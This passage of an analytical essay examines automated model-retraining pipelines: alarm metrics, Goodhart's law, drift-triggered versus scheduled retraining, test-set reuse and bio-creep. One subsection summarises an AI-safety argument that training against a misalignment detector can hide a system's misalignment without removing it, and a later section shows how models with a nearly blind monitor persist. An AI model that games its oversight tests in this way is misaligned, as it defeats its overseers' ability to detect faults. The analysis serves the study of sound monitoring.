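| Mean AUC | 0.608 | 0.661 | 0.641 |
| Mean calibration error | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
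| Volatility | 0.0321 | 0.0309 | 0.0286 |
| Cost | 0 | 45 | 12 |

Volatility here is the average year-to-year change in AUC plus the same average for calibration error. Each retraining costs 5 units and each recalibration costs 1. Rahman and Tabassum attribute the rule's 12 units to one retraining and two recalibrations. Those add up to 7, and a charge for the initial training would explain the other 5.

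The saving is substantial on either count, and the loss of AUC is modest. The advantage in volatility is much less certain, because the 95% intervals for the rule (0.026 to 0.069) and for yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066) almost coincide. The drift thresholds were also chosen by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years, so a bank that had to set them in advance would probably do worse. The analysis also assumes that all of a year's defaults are known by the end of it, which is not true of real loans.

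Rahman and Tabassum say the rule acts only when drift coincides with a loss of reliability, but as written it requires both conditions only when drift is moderate. When drift is low, the rule does nothing even if the model has become unreliable. If the relation between features and defaults changed while the applicants stayed the same, the rule would leave the model in place however badly it performed.

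### Two models with a quiet alarm

These faults all concern whether the alarm fires when its metric should move. Even a perfectly accurate metric can omit most of what the operators want. Suppose retraining could leave the fraud pipeline with either of two models, both of which would screen the same daily payments as before.

| Per day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 1,000 | 8,000 |
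| Frauds caught | 440 | 440 |
| Honest payments blocked | 560 | 7,560 |
| Payments approved | 99,000 | 92,000 |
| Frauds missed | 60 | 60 |
| Missed frauds per 10,000 approved | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The alarm fires above 10, so neither model triggers it. Model B turns away 7,000 more honest customers a day than model A but stops no additional fraud, and its alarm metric is only 0.4 higher. With 60 missed frauds, the rate does not exceed 10 until approved payments fall below 60,000, so a model could block 40,000 payments a day and still be terminal.

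Some other metrics would do better here, though not an index on the inputs, since both models receive the same payments. The total error rate would separate them easily, at 0.62% for A and 7.62% for B, but the bank can't compute it without knowing which blocked payments were legitimate, and it seldom finds out. When the blocked share rises from 1% to 8%, the two-bin index on decisions rises only to 0.151, barely above DataRobot's default threshold. That figure assumes the reference data still come from a model like A. If retraining resets the reference to model B's output, the index starts again from zero.

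### Misplaced critical states and the control of aim

Ashby described this problem in *Design for a Brain*, where it comes first in his list of ways an ultrastable system can fail. The system's critical states may not stand in the proper relation to the limits of its essential variables, so it may seek an inappropriate goal or take no action when an essential variable is close to its limit. For example, animals spit out strychnine because it tastes intensely bitter, but they have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. Ashby also describes a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Her mother several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

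Model B is a case of the inappropriate goal. The bank's essential variable is something like its total losses, including the loss of customers who leave after their cards fail in a shop. But the only critical state is on the rate of missed fraud, so the loop can settle on a model that keeps this rate low by blocking honest payments. These blocked payments correspond to the tasteless poison, because the alarm doesn't measure them.

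Ashby also concluded, under the heading "The control of aim", that whatever controls an ultrastable system's sensor controls its goal. The system receives information about its surroundings through the sensor, and changing the sensor changes the goal. In his example, the system has critical states at 0 and 10, and the sensor converts an outside quantity a into the signal 5a − 20. Only fields that keep a between 4 and 6 can last. If the sensor sends 5a + 5 instead, the same system, with its critical states unchanged, will keep a between −1 and 1. In another example, a machine that seeks light will go to red places if it has a red filter over its sensor, and to green places if someone replaces the filter with a green one.

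In a pipeline, the sensor is the code that computes the alarm metric, along with the data it uses. If the monitor computes the missed-fraud rate after one day, when 30% of the frauds are known, as in the earlier example, a reading of 10 corresponds to a true rate of about 33. The threshold in the settings file is unchanged, but the true rate can be more than three times as high before the alarm goes off. Whoever decides how long the monitor waits for labels therefore sets part of the goal, perhaps without meaning to.

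### Goodhart's law

Ashby's two points closely resemble Goodhart's law in economics, whose popular version states that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens. In its basic model, which is close to an alarm range, a regulator wants a high value of some goal G but can observe only a proxy M, so it permits only states in which M is at least c. The fraud pipeline does the same with the inequality reversed, keeping models whose rate is at most 10.

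Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M is G plus a random error, selecting for M also selects for lucky errors. Consider a fraud model that approves 99,000 payments a day and misses 104 frauds on average, or 10.5 per 10,000 payments. If frauds are independent, the daily count typically varies by about 10, so chance alone will put the model within the allowed range on about one day in three. Manheim and Garrabrant say this kind is unavoidable with any inexact metric, though a longer measurement period would reduce it here.

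Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, and model B is an example. As long as every model the bank has tried blocks about 1,000 payments a day, a lower rate of missed fraud means better protection with about the same disruption to customers, which may be why the bank picked the metric. That relation fails for a model that blocks 8,000.

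In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the connection between the metric and the goal. A teacher who changes students' grades improves the metric, but the students learn no more. A bank that made frauds harder to report would lower its missed-fraud rate in the same way, and in Ashby's terms it would have changed the sensor. Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. The missed-fraud rate measures the number of frauds, not the amount stolen, so thieves who switch from many small purchases to a few large ones could lower it while stealing more.

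How much harm follows depends partly on how hard the system optimises the metric. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) recommends using a metric to set a standard instead of maximising it, because many failures come from too much optimisation. An alarm range is a standard of this kind. A loop that stops at the first model with a rate below 10 does not go on to stranger models with a rate of 2. This is an advantage of the simple retraining loop, and it applies less to pipelines that tune their settings against the metric. But a standard also does not rank model A above model B once both have met it.

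In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analysed mathematically how increasing optimisation of a proxy affects the goal. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the goal, from a strong form in which it does harm. Which form applies depends on how often very large gaps between proxy and goal occur. For the fraud pipeline, it therefore matters how often training produces anything like model B, and the alarm metric gives almost no information about that.

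### Several metrics at once

The natural response is to add a metric for whatever the first one omits. If a second alarm fires when a model blocks more than 1.5% of payments, it will catch model B, which blocks 8%, but not model A, which blocks 1%. Manheim argues that even crude measures of a neglected outcome can help. A school rated only on reading and arithmetic is under pressure to cut art lessons, and just recording the hours spent on art relieves some of that pressure. *Building less-flawed metrics* also favours keeping the measures separate in some cases, since an overall figure can hide what is happening in subgroups.

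For this to work in a pipeline, any one of the metrics must be able to trigger the alarm. Rahman and Tabassum's rule for moderate drift instead requires both of its conditions to be met. This reduces false alarms but lets through a model that fails on only one, such as model B. Letting either metric trigger the alarm would catch model B but give the bank more false alarms.

More metrics help less when they share a weakness. Manheim's example is a school that adds tests in more subjects when the students are cheating on tests. If the bank's feed of customer disputes breaks down, every metric that relies on it will improve, including the number of missed frauds, their total value and the overall error rate. The limit on blocked payments would still work, since it does not use disputes, but it would not respond to the missed frauds.

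Some gap remains whichever metrics the alarm uses. *Putting Psychology to the Test* recommends evaluating models on a whole battery of tasks to mitigate Goodhart's law, but warns that this cannot protect against every side effect. Manheim and Garrabrant also expect similar dynamics whether there is one metric or several. A third fraud model could match all of model A's figures and pass both alarms even if all 560 honest payments it blocked came from one small country.

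## Retraining and the test a new model must pass

A gap in the alarm metric does damage only when retraining produces a model with a fault that the metric misses and the pipeline deploys that model. How often this happens depends on how the pipeline produces and tests replacement models.

### How a pipeline makes a replacement

The operator has to choose which cases to train on. A short window of recent cases consists mostly of the new pattern but may be too small to learn from, while a long window dilutes the new pattern with old cases. Dasari trained each replacement on a small buffer of recent cases. On loan data, with models that also adjusted slightly after every loan, retraining this way on a schedule gave 70.2% accuracy, compared with 71.5% without retraining. Dasari attributes the difference to each replacement briefly losing what the old model had learned.

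Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the Unknown*, studied models that forecast server load at the Dutch bank ING. These models retrain on all the data collected so far. On one server, where the load changed abruptly and often, the forecasts stayed poor after the first retraining, probably because it came too soon after a change for the data to contain much of the new pattern.

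The next choice is between training from scratch, which discards the old weights, and fine-tuning, which starts from them and adjusts them on new cases. Fine-tuning usually takes less computation, but a fine-tuned model tends to stay close to the old one and keep its faults. Automated search, as in DataRobot's Autopilot, departs furthest from the old model. ING also searches over settings when it retrains, but only over a small set, for lack of time. The model that wins a large search has usually done well partly by luck on the cases used to choose it, so its score on them overstates its quality. The acceptance test therefore needs cases that the search did not use.

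In the acceptance test, the new model and the incumbent (the model now in service) should score the same recent cases. Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine learning competitions, that comparing two models case by case is far more sensitive than comparing their averages if the models tend to fail on the same cases. If two fraud models disagree on only 200 of 100,000 payments, only those 200 can show which is better. But the operator also wants the newest labelled cases most for training, and there are few of them when labels arrive late.

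### Alarms against schedules

Four recent studies compare rules for deciding when to retrain. In all of them, a retrained model replaces the old one without having to beat it first, so the results are about timing and provide little evidence about acceptance tests.

The largest study is Dasari's, with 3,933 simulation runs of a simple linear classifier. The artificial streams had 10,000 cases each, with drift starting halfway through. The drift was abrupt, gradual (spread over 1,000 cases) or recurring (switching back and forth every 1,000 cases). Dasari also used streams of 50,000 cases made from loans and from real network traffic, where the task was to spot attacks. The pipeline could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. One policy spread these retrainings evenly. Another retrained when the error rate over the last 200 cases exceeded a threshold. A third used ADWIN, a drift detector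 that fires when the average errors in two parts of a recent window differ by more than chance would explain.

The table gives accuracy after the drift on the artificial streams, for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
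| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule's lead under abrupt and gradual drift is statistically significant, but the error threshold's lead under recurring drift is not. On the network data with abrupt drift, the schedule reached 88.4%, the error threshold 78.0% and ADWIN 61.8%. However, Dasari had only three streams from each real dataset.

The error threshold triggered retraining too early, and ADWIN triggered it too rarely. In a fast pipeline, the error threshold triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. The three budgets also average 11.7, so no retrainings were left when the drift came, and accuracy under abrupt drift was 49.3%, about the same as never retraining. Accuracy was much higher in a slower pipeline, at 71.7%, because no retraining could start while another was in progress, which left some of the budget for later. Under gradual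 drift, ADWIN used only 30% of its budget because the error rose too slowly to produce a sharp contrast within the window.

Dasari's result depends heavily on the cap and the threshold. A bank without a fixed cap would use extra computing time on false alarms but could still retrain when real drift arrived. On the artificial data, the threshold was 27% and the normal error rate before the drift was 23.8%. Over 200 independent cases, this error rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so the reading would exceed 27% by chance about one time in seven. Dasari chose this threshold from a range because it gave few false alarms in calibration, but it gave many on other streams. The experiment therefore partly shows what happens when the critical state is too close to normal operation.

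A real fraud dataset caused similar trouble for ADWIN, which used its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations during calibration. Dasari excluded the dataset from the main experiment because its features shifted without a consistent loss of accuracy.

The choice of retraining policy hardly mattered when the model made a small adjustment after every case. None of the 54 comparisons in this mode showed a difference large enough to matter in practice, even against never retraining. But such a model needs the correct label soon after each prediction, and Dasari assumed immediate labels throughout, which a fraud model does not get.

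The results were closer in the ING study. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues used about nine months of processor and memory data from eight servers, which gave 16 series with a model for each. They compared ING's monthly retraining with checking a drift detector every week and retraining only if it had fired, which avoided between 50% and 67% of the retrainings. Compared with monthly retraining, the forecast error was lower on seven series, the same on one and higher on eight. Across all 16 series, the error rose by about 0.8% on average, entirely because of the server with the abrupt changes in load, where it rose by 5.7% for processor use and 19.2% for memory. On the other 14 series, it fell by about 0.8% on average.

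ING's detector monitors the shape of the load data, not the model's errors. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Kwak, Jung and Park, 2027) describes an alarm that uses the errors directly. The system trains a small second model to predict whether the forecaster's average error will be higher over the next 48 hours than over the last 48. When the prediction is unusually high compared with earlier ones, the system fine-tunes the forecaster on the latest 1,000 time steps, provided at least 100 hours have passed since the last retraining.

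Kwak and colleagues tested this on eight public datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather, with three kinds of forecasting model. Among seven policies, the learned trigger had the best average rank for every kind of model. Its advantage over a regular schedule was statistically significant for two of the three. The schedule ranked ahead of two standard drift detectors for two kinds of model and slightly behind ADWIN for the third. An alarm can therefore beat a schedule, but this one had to be trained to recognize a coming rise in error.

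To separate the effect of timing from that of frequency, Kwak and colleagues also tested an evenly spaced schedule with the same number of retrainings as the learned trigger. The learned trigger did better on seven of the eight datasets, and the even schedule did worse than no retraining on four. These results are hard to reconcile with the main ones, which weakens what would otherwise look like strong evidence for good timing. On one dataset, a schedule with 16 retrainings has an error of 0.451 in the main comparison, while the matched schedule, with about 17, has an error of 0.562. One extra retraining should not make that much difference, and there is no obvious explanation for the gap.

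Only Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested delayed labels. They used a bandit algorithm, which learns from the results of its choices, to decide after each batch of 200 flights whether to fine-tune a model that predicts late arrivals. Over six runs, the algorithm updated the model after 1.6% of batches, compared with 9.9% for updates at a fixed interval. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of late flights it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was also higher (0.207 against 0.172). Delaying the labels by up to ten batches did not lower the score.

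These figures are weak evidence. Balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.506 for the bandit and 0.509 for the fixed interval. About 17.5% of the flights were late, so labelling every flight late would give an F1 of 0.30, higher than any policy in the comparison. The entry for a model that never retrains is zero on every measure, including balanced accuracy, so it can't serve as a baseline. F1 was also highest with the longest delay, which would be surprising if the score reflected what the model had learned from its labels.

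On this evidence, alarms are most useful when changes are infrequent, retraining is expensive and the alarm is well calibrated. They can then avoid half or more of the retrainings with little loss of accuracy, much as they did in Rahman and Tabassum's loan experiment. A schedule is safer when drift is too gradual for the detector to catch, or when the data change again before the detector is ready. It is still unknown whether alarms help when labels take weeks to arrive. Dasari expects delay to hurt alarms based on errors, which seems likely, since such an alarm can't fire until the errors are known.

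### Recovery without repair

After an alarm and a retraining, the metric often returns to its range, but some of that recovery would have happened without the new model. Alarms fire on extreme readings, and an extreme reading is usually partly due to chance. Chance is unlikely to push the next reading as far in the same direction, so on average it's milder. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

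Suppose a fraud model misses an average of 80 frauds a day out of 99,000 approved payments, a rate of 8.1 per 10,000. The alarm fires when the rate exceeds 10 per 10,000, which takes 100 missed frauds. If frauds are independent, chance alone will set off the alarm on about 1.7% of days, or six times a year. The day after such an alarm, the same model would miss about 80 frauds, and the alarm would almost certainly not fire. If the pipeline had retrained overnight, the new model would seem to have lowered the rate by a fifth, even if it was no better than the old one.

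Real changes can also reverse by themselves. On the ING server with the abrupt changes, a model that was never updated had a severe rise in processor forecast error in the first weeks, then a steep fall. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues infer that the load had returned to its earlier pattern. If ING had replaced the model at the peak, the new model would have been credited with the fall in error.

Kwak and colleagues roughly measured how often this happens by checking, for each retraining, whether the errors of a never-retrained model were about to rise above their recent average. This was true of 52% of ADWIN's triggers, hardly more than the 48% for a regular schedule, and of 71% of the learned trigger's. After the other ADWIN triggers, errors would have stayed level or fallen without any retraining. Some of these retrainings may still have been worthwhile, because errors can stay level at a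 high value.

The right comparison is therefore with what the old model would have done over the same period, which a before-and-after comparison doesn't show. A bank can estimate this by keeping the old model on a random share of payments for some weeks. This could also reveal that retraining made results worse. Kwak and colleagues' learned trigger was the best policy overall, but on one exchange-rate dataset it increased the error of one kind of forecaster by 20% compared with never retraining.

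### How long a trial must run

Ashby's point that a trial must run long enough for success to show is hard to apply when labels arrive late. Just after the bank replaces a model, the first readings can make the new one look better or worse than it is, depending on how the monitor dates a missed fraud.

Suppose the old model misses 150 frauds a day and the pipeline replaces it with one that misses 60. As in the earlier example, 30% of frauds come to light within a day. If the monitor counts each fraud on the day it comes to light, the first day's count includes 18 frauds that the new model missed and 105 that the old one missed earlier. The rate is 12.4 per 10,000, so the alarm fires again. A pipeline that reacts at once would start to replace a good model because of frauds the old one missed. The rate falls to 10 only when the new model has run long enough for about 57% of a day's frauds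 to come to light.

If the monitor instead counts each fraud on the day of the payment, the old model's mistakes no longer affect the replacement's results. But even a replacement as poor as the old model then looks good on its first day, just as the first day after the drift looked good in the worked example. At Nguyen and colleagues' pace, such a model triggers the alarm between one and ten days later.

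Waiting also has a drawback, as Ashby's warning about overlong trials implies. If the bank runs the poor model for ten days before judging it, it misses 900 more frauds than it would with the good one. Some pipelines build in a fixed wait, such as the 100 hours in Kwak and colleagues' system. ING's detector stops after each alarm until it has collected enough new data to serve as a reference. This prevents repeated alarms about the same change, but Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues suspect that on the troublesome server the detector missed a later change during the pause. The right wait depends on how fast labels arrive and how fast the data change. If the data change faster than the labels arrive, conditions will have changed before the pipeline can judge a model, however long it waits.

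### Trying again until something passes

A test with a low error rate can still pass an inadequate model if the pipeline retrains and tests many times. Suppose every model the pipeline produces is inadequate, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one passes within n tries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% for 10 tries and 64% for 20. In this case, a pipeline that retrains until a model passes will eventually put an inadequate one into service, after 20 tries on average. These figures are a worst case, because if some candidates are good, one of them may pass first.

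The operator can make the test stricter. If the chance of a lucky pass is 0.5% on each try, the chance of at least one in 10 tries is just under 5%. But a stricter test also fails more good models, unless the test set is larger.

This calculation assumes fresh test cases for every try. If the cases were reused, an identical model would get the same result each time, but the pipeline submits different models. If it uses earlier scores to choose the next settings, each score provides a little information about that test set, and the models gradually come to fit its quirks. Statisticians call this reuse adaptive because each choice depends on earlier results from the same data.

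Blum and Hardt showed how far this can go by attacking a competition leaderboard. They submitted lists of random guesses to a contest with 12,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. They kept the lists that scored at least 50% and combined them by majority vote, which added up each list's slight advantage over chance on those 4,000 labels. A rough calculation suggests that 400 random lists would give a public score of about 57%. The combined list was right only half the time on the other 8,000 labels, because it contained no information about them.

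Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, the participant sees the old best score again, so small lucky gains give no information to build on. A version without a preset margin requires the improvement to exceed the typical chance variation in the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Under the attack, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows at least as fast as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test cases. The Ladder's worst-case error grows as the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies √k by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter.

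Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, offer a more general method, the reusable holdout. The developer has access to the test set, or holdout, only through an algorithm, which checks whether the model's average score on the training data is close to its average on the holdout. If it is, the developer gets only a confirmation. If not, the algorithm returns a score with random noise added. The developer can ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as only a limited number of them expose overfitting. Dwork and colleagues also analyse a version that, much like a pass-or-fail acceptance test, answers only yes or no, for example to whether accuracy is above a set value.

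The danger is easier to demonstrate than to find in ordinary use. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed, because the participants had overfitted very little. They suggest that people who use a test set only to check for clear improvements are in effect already following the Ladder. An automated search that uses every small difference in score would not be protected from overfitting in this way.

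Both methods also assume that the test cases come from the same distribution as future cases. Drift changes that distribution, so a pipeline needs new test cases anyway, and replacing them reduces reuse. But recent test sets are small. At the fraud rate in the running example, 10,000 recent payments contain only about 50 frauds, so on each try a model is more likely to pass by luck than it would be with a larger set.

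### Bio-creep

Even without lucky passes, a series of reasonable approvals can lead to a bad model. In drug trials, a new drug often has to show only that it's not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, small permitted losses can add up. Medical statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined whether it could happen to medical software that updates itself. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed letting manufacturers deploy updates without further review if they followed a procedure agreed in advance.

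Feng and colleagues judged each model by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update is acceptable if neither measure is more than 5 percentage points worse than the reference model's and at least one is better. They compared these approval rules:

- Blind: approve every update.
- Reset: test each update against the model now in service.
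- Baseline: test each update against the original model.
- Fixed: keep the original model forever.
- BAC (bad approval count): test each update against every model approved so far, with a limit on the expected number of bad approvals.
- BABR (bad approval and benchmark ratios): as BAC, but with a limit that loosens when updates bring real improvements.

BAC starts with an allowance of 0.2 expected bad approvals over a moving window of 15 time steps. Each new candidate uses up some of the allowance, and that share returns when the candidate's test leaves the window. BAC tests each candidate against the approved models from oldest to newest, and the candidate fails at the first one it can't match. In BABR, the manufacturer earns extra allowance whenever an approved model proves better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues did not reward approval alone, because a manufacturer could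 collect any number of approvals by alternating between two models that are each an acceptable replacement for the other.

They tested the rules in simulations with 50 runs each. In the first, every proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures swapped at each update. Each new model was acceptable compared with the one before it, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, the proposed models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The third, which repeatedly trained a simple model on a growing dataset, was the closest to ordinary retraining. The table gives sensitivity, and specificity followed the same pattern.

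| Rule | Slow decline, final model | Ups and downs, final model | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 |
| Blind | uninformative | 0.711 | 0.922 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 |

Reset produced bio-creep in the first simulation. It approved almost nine replacements on average, and sensitivity fell by more than 7 percentage points, to 0.715. Baseline prevented this because it kept comparing candidates with the original model. But in the second simulation, once the models had become much better than the original, Baseline approved almost any candidate, including those that caused large losses in performance. BAC and BABR did well in both simulations because a candidate had to match the whole record.

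With growing data, however, Blind did best, because nearly all the updates were improvements and the strict rules' tests only delayed them. The delay also lowered accuracy in another simulation, where every proposed model was 4 points better than the current one. Bio-creep is thus a risk mainly when a pipeline's candidates are often slightly worse than the current model. The first simulation was designed to produce such candidates, and it doesn't show how often ordinary retraining produces them.

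For a pipeline that retrains because of drift, the most important result comes from the last simulation, in which the models' performance rose and fell over time. BAC still worked as long as the ranking of the models stayed the same. When the ranking changed, models that were worse on average looked better at certain moments, and BAC approved some of them. Its average sensitivity was then 0.687, compared with 0.712 for never updating, and its final model's sensitivity was 0.633, compared with 0.773. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either rule. The follow-up *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) looks for approval rules that control errors when the data shift.

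Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic rule can both limit mistakes indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest a thorough expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

In the fraud pipeline, the alarm threshold gives some protection against creep because it doesn't move with the incumbent. The alarm fires once the known rate of missed fraud exceeds 10, however many replacements the pipeline has made. Quantities without a fixed limit have no such protection. Suppose the acceptance test lets a new model block up to 10% more payments than the incumbent, provided it misses no more fraud. Model A blocks 1,000 payments a day. After 22 replacements that each used the full tolerance, the number would be about 8,100, slightly more than model B blocks, and every replacement would have passed the test.

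## Which models the loop keeps

A retraining loop selects models at two points. The acceptance test determines which candidates go into service, and the alarm determines how long each one stays. A model with a fault that neither measures can have an advantage at both points. The size of the advantage depends on how often retraining produces such models and how long they last. The next three subsections use invented numbers to show how this works.

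### Which candidates pass

Suppose a share a of the candidates behaves as intended, and the rest depart from intended behaviour in some way. The intended ones pass the test with probability p and the departing ones with probability q. Among the candidates that pass, the share that behaves as intended is

ap / (ap + (1 − a)q)

If a = 0.6, p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, then 60 of every 100 candidates behave as intended, and 54 of these pass. Four of the other 40 also pass. So 54 of the 58 that pass, or 93%, behave as intended.

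The number of retries doesn't affect this figure. Each time a candidate fails, the pipeline draws another from the same population, so the one that eventually passes is a random pick from all the candidates that would pass. The earlier example of lucky passes, in which an inadequate model was bound to pass eventually, is the special case a = 0.

The same test is much less useful when the intended solution is hard to find. If a is only 0.1, nine intended candidates and nine departing ones out of every 100 pass, so the intended share of those that pass falls to 50%.

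The claim about retries also assumes that a is known and stays the same. Suppose half of the bank's alarms come from new kinds of fraud, for which a is 0.6, and half come from faulty data, for which a is 0.05. If the first candidate passes, the chance that it behaves as intended is 81%. That chance falls to 52% if three candidates fail before one passes, and to 38% if five fail, because each failure makes it more likely that the data are faulty. A bank therefore has reason to distrust a model that passes after many others have failed.

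### Filtering and training against the test

In the formula, the test only filters models, which the pipeline produces without regard to the test. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, compares this filtering with training against the test. The post is about AI systems whose aims may differ from those of their developers, but the argument applies to other tests too. In its example, only 10% of training ideas produce an aligned system, one with the intended aims. The test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. A developer who discards every system that fails and tries another idea ends up with an aligned one 50% of the time, as with a = 0.1 above.

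The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. The post assumes that a small change of weights can turn any misaligned system that fails into a misaligned one that passes. Training would then probably make that change, which hides the misalignment without removing it. Nearly every system would pass, and the share of passing systems that are aligned would return to about 10%.

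The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a phrase, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so the first person to walk past gets a chatbot to translate it. Both use the same test, but only Bob's candidates can prepare for it.

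In the fraud pipeline, the equivalent of Bob's poster would be a tuning step that makes the model block more and more payments until the missed-fraud rate falls below 10. This step could turn many failing models into ones like model B, which blocked 8,000 payments a day. If it raised q from 0.1 to 0.8 while a stayed at 0.6, the intended share among passing models would fall from 93% to 63%.

Filtering helps little when both the candidates and the test are poor. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, filtering raises their share to 2%. This caveat appears in the post, along with the point that a few decent detectors could together match one very good one if they are independent. When a = 0.1, a second test with the same error rates and independent errors would raise the share from 50% to 90%. Metrics that rely on the same feed of customer disputes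 would not have independent errors.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test can also raise a. It uses the odds form of Bayes' rule, in which the odds that a passing model behaves as intended are a/(1 − a) times p/q. Training against the test tends to lower p/q, but it could still help overall if a rises enough. In the fraud example, p/q falls from 9 to about 1.1, so a would have to rise from 0.6 to 0.92 to compensate.

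This is a large rise. But when a bank trains a model on recent frauds the old one missed, it trains on nearly the same thing its alarm measures, and many of the resulting models really are better.

Successive tries may also not be independent, according to the reply, because the ideas behind them usually come from the same people and share the same flaws. The reply recommends using a good test to identify and drop bad training ideas rather than retrying at random. For the bank, this might mean giving up short training windows after several models trained on them have failed.

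### How long each kind of model stays

A model stays in service until the alarm fires. Suppose each kind of model has a fixed probability of being installed at each retraining and its own average time in service. Over a long period, the share of time the pipeline spends with a given kind is that kind's probability multiplied by its average time, divided by the sum of these products over all kinds.

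| Kind of model | Share of models installed | Average time to next alarm | Product | Share of time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | 70% | 6 months | 4.2 | 32% |
| Departs from intended behaviour | 25% | 12 months | 3.0 | 23% |
| Comes with a nearly blind monitor | 5% | 120 months | 6.0 | 45% |

The departing models last longer than the intended ones here because some faults make the alarm less likely to go off. A model that blocks payments as freely as model B may catch part of a new type of fraud by accident, so its missed-fraud rate takes longer to reach 10. The third kind lasts longest because almost nothing sets off the alarm. Such a model might be good when the bank installs it, but over ten years the fraud would change and the alarm would give little warning.

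Only one in 20 deployed models would have a nearly blind monitor, but such a model would be in service almost half the time.

If the third kind of model never triggers the alarm, the pipeline stops retraining once it installs one, and that model stays until a person removes it. On average, the pipeline would first install 19 other models, lasting about 7.6 months each, so it would take about 144 months to reach that point.

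All this assumes that retraining can affect the monitor. If the monitor's code, data sources and reference data stay the same whichever model is in service, retraining can't produce the third kind. The other two would then account for 58% and 42% of the time. Departing models would still be over-represented, since they make up only 26% of the models installed. The assumption is realistic for some pipelines, since replacing a model in DataRobot's software can change parts of the monitor.

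The result is also sensitive to the numbers. If models of the third kind lasted 24 months instead of 120, their share of the time would fall from 45% to 14%. The formula assumes that each retraining starts afresh, so their share would be higher than 45% if the damage to the monitor outlasted the model that caused it.

Another assumption is that only the alarm removes a model. Suppose the bank also replaced any model after 12 months in service, and each model would otherwise last exactly the average time for its kind. The third kind's share of the time would fall to 8%. A pipeline that retrained every month regardless of the alarm would spend 70%, 25% and 5% of its time with the three kinds, the same as their shares of installed models. Comparisons of accuracy over a few months would not detect this advantage of scheduled retraining.

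The long-run shares also take a long time to reach, since with these numbers a single pipeline gets a model of the third kind about once in 22 years. The shares would be more relevant to a company with a hundred pipelines. If the pipelines all started at the same time and alarms came at random at the average rates, about 5% of them would have a nearly blind monitor at the start and a little under 30% would after five years.

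### Ashby on permanence and disturbance

Ashby made a similar argument about fields in *Design for a Brain*. He wrote that a terminal field is more important than the fields before it simply because it is permanent and they are transient. The longer one watches the system, the less the transient fields count. He compared this with natural selection, in which poorly adapted individuals keep appearing but become insignificant over long periods. Sometimes fields differ only in how long they persist, but he thought even a small difference could be "overwhelming on incessant repetition".

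A persistent field need not be a good one, but Ashby expected small random disturbances to destroy most of the bad ones. If the variables normally rest close to a critical state, a small disturbance is enough to push them into it and change the parameters, whereas a field that holds them near the centre of the allowed region survives the same disturbance. After many disturbances in random directions, the remaining fields are mostly those that keep the variables well away from their limits. Ashby called this process "roughing it".

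In the fraud pipeline, daily variation in the number of frauds favours models with a comfortable margin below the alarm limit. A model that misses 94 frauds a day on average, just under the limit of 99, will probably set off the alarm by chance within a week, whereas one that misses 60 almost never will.

Disturbances do not help against a blind monitor. A disturbance can destroy a field only by pushing some variable to a critical state, and in a pipeline that variable is the monitor's reading. If the reading barely responds to fraud, a wave of fraud that would expose any other model leaves the reading in the middle of its range. This field is very robust by Ashby's criterion. Stronger disturbances would make matters worse, because they shorten the time that the other models last. If they halved the first two times in the table to 3 and 6 months, the third kind's share of the time would rise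 from 45% to over 60%.

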